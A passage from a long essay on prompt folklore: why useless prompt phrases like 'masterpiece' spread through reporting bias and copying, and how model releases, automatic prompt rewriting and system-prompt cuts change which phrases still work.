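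Suppose a user is 90% sure that a phrase works and gets a bad answer. If the user was also 90% sure that everything else was in order, belief in the phrase drops to 47%. If the user was only 20% sure of that, belief drops only to 88%. Ten failures in a row would still reduce it to about 49%, even if the user could blame something else each time. But chatbot users seldom see ten failures in a row, and each good answer may restore some of their confidence.

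Chatbot users often suspect that the company has updated the model, and someone whose prompt phrase fails could blame an update instead of the phrase. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that people often attributed shorter or shallower replies to model updates or stricter censorship. "It's broken...this new update SUCKS," one wrote. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), another study of Reddit, quotes a user's complaint that "Something is off with GPT-5." These users reported bad results publicly, but they blamed the model. If people do the same when a phrase fails, even a well-publicised failure may do little harm to the phrase's reputation.

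The excuse that the chatbot has changed is sometimes true. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on chatbots that were asked the same questions every day. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its answers changed for the rest of the month. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found that ratings of a chatbot app varied from one version to the next, and that dissatisfied users often compared the new version with an older one.

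None of these studies asked users about a particular phrase, so "the model was updated" is only a plausible counterpart to the Azande explanations. This excuse would be hard to refute, because a phrase that does nothing today might have worked last month. But users can test whether the phrase is worth keeping by running the same tasks with and without it on the same day, when an update should affect both sets of answers.

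Hong then asks why small private doubts don't build up and lead a whole community to give up a ritual. One reason is reporting bias, since people forget failures or keep them quiet. Another is that people assume others who perform the ritual believe in it, when many may be doing it from habit or as a precaution. Similarly, a newcomer who sees "masterpiece" in one prompt after another can't tell how many of those users believe it works, because some may have pasted a template.

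Prompt users have written records and controlled trials, which Hong says traditional societies usually lacked. Researchers have collected millions of prompts and tested insulting prompts on thousands of questions. These results can correct prompt folklore only if they reach the people who use it, but a post about a phrase that doesn't work is unlikely to be as popular as one about a new trick.

Beliefs may also spread because some people benefit from them. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, argue that specialists in magic benefit when a community blames misfortune on sorcery, and so have an interest in promoting that belief. They admit that this doesn't explain why everyone else puts up so little "sales resistance". People who sell prompts similarly benefit from the belief that special wording matters, but that can't be the main reason phrases spread, because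 many of the best-known ones are free.

### When copying improves a technique

Copying also spreads methods that work, including some that nobody understands. De Barra and colleagues mention that healers in West Africa used smallpox scabs to make people immune, and that the malaria drug artemisinin comes from ancient Chinese medicine.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, tested whether copying alone is enough. In two experiments with 450 people each, participants adjusted four settings to earn as much as possible. They worked in chains of five, and each person could see the last two combinations of settings in the chain and what those had earned. For some chains, the earnings followed the physics of a rolling wheel. For others, the researchers assigned earnings to the combinations at random, so there was no pattern to learn.

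Earnings still rose along the random chains, by an average of 1.29 pence per person in the first experiment and 0.97 in the second. People tried new settings, and those who found a good one could pass it on. Chains with a real pattern earned more overall, so reasoning helped, but earnings could improve without it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, likewise concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for improvement.

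*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports a repeat of an earlier wheel experiment in Gothenburg, but concludes that "social learning is inseparable from causal reasoning". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the random chains, where people had no causes to reason about and still improved.

Those chains had an advantage that prompt users lack, because the same settings always earned the same amount, so anyone who copied a good solution could rely on it. The plant game was less predictable, but players with grey plants still improved, so copying can work despite a moderate amount of luck.

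The effects prompt users look for are often much smaller, relative to luck, than the effect in the plant game. In that game, the best solution scored roughly 110 points more than the first generation's average. That gain is about one standard deviation (the typical variation due to luck) of the score when all nine plants are fed. A phrase that raises a chatbot's success rate from 80% to 82% produces a gain of only about a twentieth of the standard deviation from one task to the next.

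This suggests that copying successful people could work well for tricks with large effects. If people get far more maths problems right by asking a model to reason step by step, others should be able to notice and copy them. But copying would do little to distinguish a phrase that raises accuracy by two percentage points from one that has no effect, so reporting bias and the phrases' appeal would have more influence on which one spreads.

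### Predictions for prompt users

Researchers have yet to test these predictions on people who share prompts:

- Posts about a phrase will show a higher success rate than a complete record of attempts with it. The logs of a public Discord channel could supply the complete record.
- A phrase that mainly prevents bad results will have a worse reputation than an equally useful one that occasionally produces spectacular results.
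- Where every attempt is public, newcomers will pick up more phrases from people who are struggling than from people who succeed quickly. This won't happen in galleries of finished pictures.
- If two invented tags have no effect on a generator, the one that sounds like the wanted result will spread further and last longer.
- After a bad answer, users will lose less faith in a phrase if they think the company may have just updated the model.

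The growing similarity of prompts on CivitAI doesn't establish any of the three mechanisms, because each could produce it, and so could copying tags that work. To separate some of these causes, a website could show some newcomers the most popular pictures with their prompts and show others a random sample of all attempts, including the failures. If reporting bias matters, newcomers who see the random sample should adopt fewer useless phrases.

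## How new models change which phrases survive

A new model can make a widely copied phrase useless, or make a previously unused one effective. Developers have changed the value of prompt tricks by training models to do what a trick used to achieve, rewriting users' prompts automatically, altering the training data behind a phrase, and telling users to give up old habits.

### Building a trick into training

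People had been adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts for about two years when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, the company trained o1 and the later o-series models to "think longer and harder". These models work through intermediate steps whether or not the user asks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, in 2025.

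Microsoft told developers that GPT-4o often benefits from "Let's think step by step", while o1 reasons in steps without it. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI advised users to leave the phrase out with o-series models and warned them against "boomer prompts", a label that confused people. VentureBeat's *How to prompt on OpenAI o1* quotes a stronger warning from OpenAI's documentation that some established techniques "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it".

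Asking a model to show its reasoning can now backfire for another reason. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from training on it, according to Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Anthropic, which has a similar safeguard, warns in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that telling the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal, and that more requests may then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who pastes in an old "show your thinking" instruction could therefore get an answer from a weaker model.

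### Rewriting prompts automatically

When software sends a prompt to DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, GPT-4 rewrites it first by default, usually adding detail. The user doesn't see the new version. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* measured the effect of this rewriting and how people's own prompts changed when they had a better model.

In December 2023, researchers asked people to copy a picture as closely as possible using at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each of the 1,893 participants in the final sample to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with most of the rewriting suppressed. Participants didn't know which one they had. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and used CLIP to measure how similar each was to the target.

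Without the usual rewriting, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 as well. The gain then splits into two parts:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

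The better model accounted for 0.0084 (51%) of the gain and the changed prompts for 0.0079 (48%), with the rest due to rounding. The new prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so the extra words seem to have helped only when the model could use them. The 48% figure is a loose estimate, because the p-value of 0.024 implies that the prompts' contribution could be anywhere from roughly 0.001 to 0.015.

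When GPT-4 rewrote their prompts as usual, DALL-E 3 users beat DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069, so the rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the better model. GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording in ways that didn't suit the target picture.

The results differed when people had more freedom. In the summer of 2025, another 1,857 participants designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a Vermont brewery that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. DALL-E 3 produced much better logos than DALL-E 2. The model accounted for 93% of the gain and changed prompts for about 7%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Rewriting the prompts had no clear effect either. The researchers used GPT-4.1 nano to judge the logos but couldn't calibrate it against human raters because the raters disagreed too much with one another.

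This is good evidence that people adapt their prompts to a model, but it doesn't show that stock phrases helped them. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of longer and shorter prompts, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra words added information. But "masterpiece" is a noun and "detailed" is an adjective, so that measure can't distinguish a description of the target from a string of modifiers.

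Hidden rewriting also makes phrases harder to test. If a user adds "8k", GPT-4 may keep it, expand it or drop it before the generator makes the picture. The user sees the combined effect of the phrase and the rewriting, so the same prompt could give a different result if OpenAI changed only the rewriting.

### Changing the data behind a phrase

Stable Diffusion 2 is a well-known but doubtful example of new data making artists' names less effective in prompts. After Stability AI released it in November 2022, users complained that Rutkowski's name no longer worked as it had. But the company had also replaced the text encoder, the separately trained program that turns a prompt into numbers. The old encoder was trained on OpenAI's private collection of captions, and the new one on LAION's public collection. His name could therefore have lost its effect even if nobody had removed his pictures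 from the training data.

Anima-Aesthetic, from 2026, is a clearer case because CircleStone Labs documented what it removed. It removed the poor pictures as well as the quality tags, so users kept the benefit of the tags without typing them. If a developer only deleted an artist's name from the captions, users would get nothing in its place.

### Telling users to drop old habits

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing and editing software with its Claude models. Its system prompt, or system message, used to contain many rules about how the model should behave. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) describes an early round of cuts. In September 2025, Anthropic shortened the prompt from 188 lines to 169, apparently because it had trained the new model to avoid some faults that had needed quick fixes in earlier models.

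Anthropic made a much larger cut in 2026. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026), its engineer Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

One of the old rules was that Claude should write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The new prompt instructs Claude to match the surrounding code. Shihipar acknowledges that the old rule was wrong for some requests, but Anthropic accepted this because older models wrote too many incorrect comments without it. The company also deleted repeated instructions, which earlier models had sometimes needed. Shihipar writes that such practices "had become myths", which leaves open that they once worked.

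The cut didn't apply to every model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports on captured prompts that Claude Code sent. On Opus, the prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830 (a 69% cut), or to 514 with the memory feature off (81%). Two smaller models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, still got a 2,094-word prompt with the old rules. So an instruction can be out of date for a company's best model and still in use for its cheaper ones.

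Anthropic gives no scores or number of tasks for its claim, so it is hard to know how large a loss it could have measured. If it ran each prompt on a different set of 500 tasks, and Claude solved 80% with the old prompt, the test would reliably detect only drops of about seven percentage points or more. Running both prompts on the same tasks would make smaller drops detectable. The company also removed many rules at once, so some deletions may have helped and others hurt, with little change in the total. Even so, a much shorter prompt that performs about as well is worth having because it costs less to process.

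Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* extends the advice to other developers who use Claude. Some had written "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because older models used their tools too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt and might use the tool too often, so Anthropic recommends plain wording, such as "Use this tool when...". For Opus 5, it advises deleting instructions to check the answer, because they can make the model check too much. Anthropic now recommends step-by-step prompting as a fallback when a model's built-in thinking is off.

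Anthropic still gives some of the familiar advice. It recommends giving Claude a role, claiming that "even a single sentence makes a difference", and suggests modifiers such as "Go beyond the basics". Unlike "masterpiece" or "8k", that phrase at least tells the model to do more work, but Anthropic provides no test results for either recommendation.

Its advice about examples also varies. *Prompting best practices* recommends them as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, but Shihipar writes that showing the newest models examples of how to use a tool limits what they try. Both could be right, since examples narrow what a model tries, which is useful for fixing the format of a report but restrictive in a search for solutions.

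A program can now remove old phrases from prompts. Huxiu's *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了* (2026), whose title means "Anthropic engineer: stop writing prompts the old way", covers a workshop that Anthropic's Lance Martin gave in New York that October. He demonstrated a command that searches a project for lines such as "think step by step" and "double-check your work" and deletes them. In his test on about 50 invented customer-support tickets, the command lowered costs and improved performance. But Martin had planted the bad instructions himself, so the test doesn't show how much the command would improve an ordinary prompt.

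### What prompt records show

The clearest example of prompts changing after a model release comes from the CivitAI records that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic studied. Pony Diffusion XL came out in January 2024 with deliberately added tags that had no meaning in earlier generators. Strings such as "score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up" appeared in 39.58% of February's prompts and in none from the months before.

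The range of words in use then narrowed. They measured it with the effective number of words:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is each word's share of all the words used. A thousand equally common words give an effective number of 1,000, while a thousand words of which a few dominate give a much lower one. On CivitAI it fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to below 2,000 in April.

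Pictures also became more varied until February, then less varied. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic link this decline to the repetitive prompts, and the variety of prompts and of pictures did tend to move together (a correlation of 0.52). But Pony specialises in cartoon and animal characters, so its growing popularity could have made the site's pictures more alike even if prompts had stayed just as varied.

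Phrases can also fall out of use. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) compared 145,080 Midjourney prompts from mid-2022 with 936,589 from late 2023. "Artstation" was the fourth most common term in 2022 and "trending on artstation" was eighth, but neither was in the top ten by late 2023. The average prompt also became about a third shorter.

McCormack and colleagues think the likely reason is that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended these terms, which early versions needed to make good pictures but later versions didn't. They didn't test this, and their later prompts came from Midjourney, a different generator. The number of users in their samples also rose from 1,681 to 34,429. Newcomers who wanted a colouring book or a Christmas card had little reason to mention a website for game artists, whether or not the phrase improved the picture.

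Some stock phrases lasted longer. "8k" rose from third place to second, and "4k", "cinematic" and "realistic" also stayed in the top ten, while "octane render", the name of a graphics program, dropped out. This partly fits the idea of cognitive appeal, because a newcomer can guess what "realistic" should do but not "octane render". But "detailed" and "highly detailed" also dropped out, and their meaning is just as obvious.

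The main evidence for chatbots is Šekrst and Karlić's comparison of ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 2025. They found that politeness markers became less common and that people left more for the model to infer. For example, a user who might have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 could type just "to English" in 2025. Part of the change came from follow-up messages, which can rely on earlier ones. But even among opening messages, the share of task requests that named the action fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

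A preliminary sample connected with r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where people discuss prompting, showed the opposite trends. The general public's prompts may be getting shorter while enthusiasts write longer, more explicit ones. If so, prompts published as advice are becoming less representative of how most people use chatbots.

### Obsolete or renamed

Some people conclude that prompting tricks no longer matter much. *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* (Montti, 2026) attributes a version of this view to Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. OpenAI's recent advice also leaves less room for tricks. *GPT-5.5* tells users to describe the result they want and avoid step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

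Holtzman and Tan see the same history differently. They argue that researchers look down on prompting because small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects and because the field gives more credit for new algorithms and training methods. When a prompting discovery proves important, researchers rename it and stop counting it as prompting. "Let's think step by step" became "inference-time compute" once developers had built it into training. DSPy's developers advertise the library, whose prompt optimiser wrote the *Star Trek* prompt, as "programming—not prompting".

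There is a good case that prompting deserves credit for step-by-step reasoning, but developers later did more than rename the technique. Asking a model to think step by step brought out a skill it already had, while later training improved the skill itself. Adding the phrase to a GPT-4o prompt therefore doesn't make the model reason as well as o1.

The two views are compatible if they concern different people. Users can stop typing a phrase once a model does the same thing unprompted, and researchers can still discover new abilities by trying new prompts. People also still need advice. Anthropic's guide, as updated for Claude Fable 5.2, links to nine prompting pages for different models.

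When developers build working tricks into their models, the quality of the remaining folklore could fall. Suppose that 20 tricks are popular and five of them work. If developers build in four of those five and users stop typing them, only one of the remaining 16 works, so the share of tricks that work falls from 25% to about 6%. Useless phrases don't disappear this way, because there is nothing in them to build in. A newcomer would then have more reason to distrust a popular phrase than an early user had, even though the models had improved.

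### How strong is each link?

These changes count as co-evolution only if the links between users, models and scorers form a loop for the same phrases or habits. The table grades the evidence for each link.

| Link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Models change users' prompts | Longer prompts with DALL-E 3 after random assignment; Pony tags on CivitAI | Strong |
| Users' choices change scorers | The first Human Preference Score, trained on choices from a Discord server | Strong, for that scorer |
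| Scorers change models | LAION's filter; generators trained to earn higher scores | Strong |
| Scorers change users' prompts | Promptist's rewrites, for people who use them | Weak |
| Prompt tricks change later models | Step-by-step reasoning in o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | Moderate |
| Users adapt again to the changed model | Developers' advice to drop old phrases | Weak |

Random assignment rules out coincidence in the DALL-E experiment, because the people who got the newer model were otherwise like those who didn't. The Pony tags are nearly as convincing even without an experiment, since hardly anyone would type "score_8_up" unless a model had made it useful. The declines in politeness and in the use of "artstation" are weaker evidence because the users also changed.

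Developers have also responded deliberately to users. For example, they removed popular style words from the prompts used to build the second Human Preference Score, but they didn't test whether this changed which phrases worked with a later generator.

Step-by-step reasoning is the closest example of a prompt trick changing models and the new models then changing what users type. People discovered that a phrase asking for it helped, developers trained models to reason that way, and the phrase stopped helping much. However, the discovery that influenced developers came from published research rather than from users copying one another. Developers also had their own reasons to want models that reason well, so they might have built them even if the phrase had never become popular. There is no count of how often people typed it before and after o1, so we don't know whether users responded to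 the change.

The "score_9" tag is a better candidate for a feedback loop that involves ordinary users. Pony made the tag useful in 2024, CivitAI's users adopted it within weeks, and in 2026 CircleStone Labs trained a new generator, Anima, to respond to it. The company may have done so because people were already typing the tag, in which case their habit kept the phrase working in a later model. Or it may simply have found the Pony project's aesthetic predictor convenient, in which case the match between the habit and the model would be a side effect.

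Anthropic went through a faster version of this cycle with Claude Code. It wrote prompt rules to correct a model's faults, trained better models and then deleted the rules. These rules weren't prompt folklore, because Anthropic made both the prompt and the model, ran tests and could change either. Communities of users lack such a quick and reliable way to learn that a phrase has stopped helping.

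### Fair tests and release dates

Claude Opus 4.6 was released on February 5, 2026, and Opus 4.7 followed 70 days later, on April 16 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Claude Fable 5 came out 54 days after that, on June 9 (desty, 2026, *A New Tier Appeared Above Opus*). At one release every 70 days, a user who needed 600 days to detect a two-point gain would finish more than eight releases behind. Running every task with both versions of the prompt would cut the test to about 120 days, which is still longer than either gap between releases.

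In 70 days, someone who gives a chatbot 20 tasks a day could try a phrase on 700 tasks and leave it out of another 700. If the chatbot normally succeeds 80% of the time, that would be enough to detect a gain of about six percentage points. So one person can test a trick with a large effect before the next model arrives, but not one with the small effects that most studies of tone have looked for.

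Companies and research groups can run thousands of tasks at once, so the release schedule is less of an obstacle for them. Users can also avoid the problem for a while by staying with an older model. Kumar and Dobariya were still testing GPT-4o in July 2026, almost two years after o1 came out. Their results are useful to people who still use GPT-4o, but anyone who tries the same openings on a newer model has to test them again.
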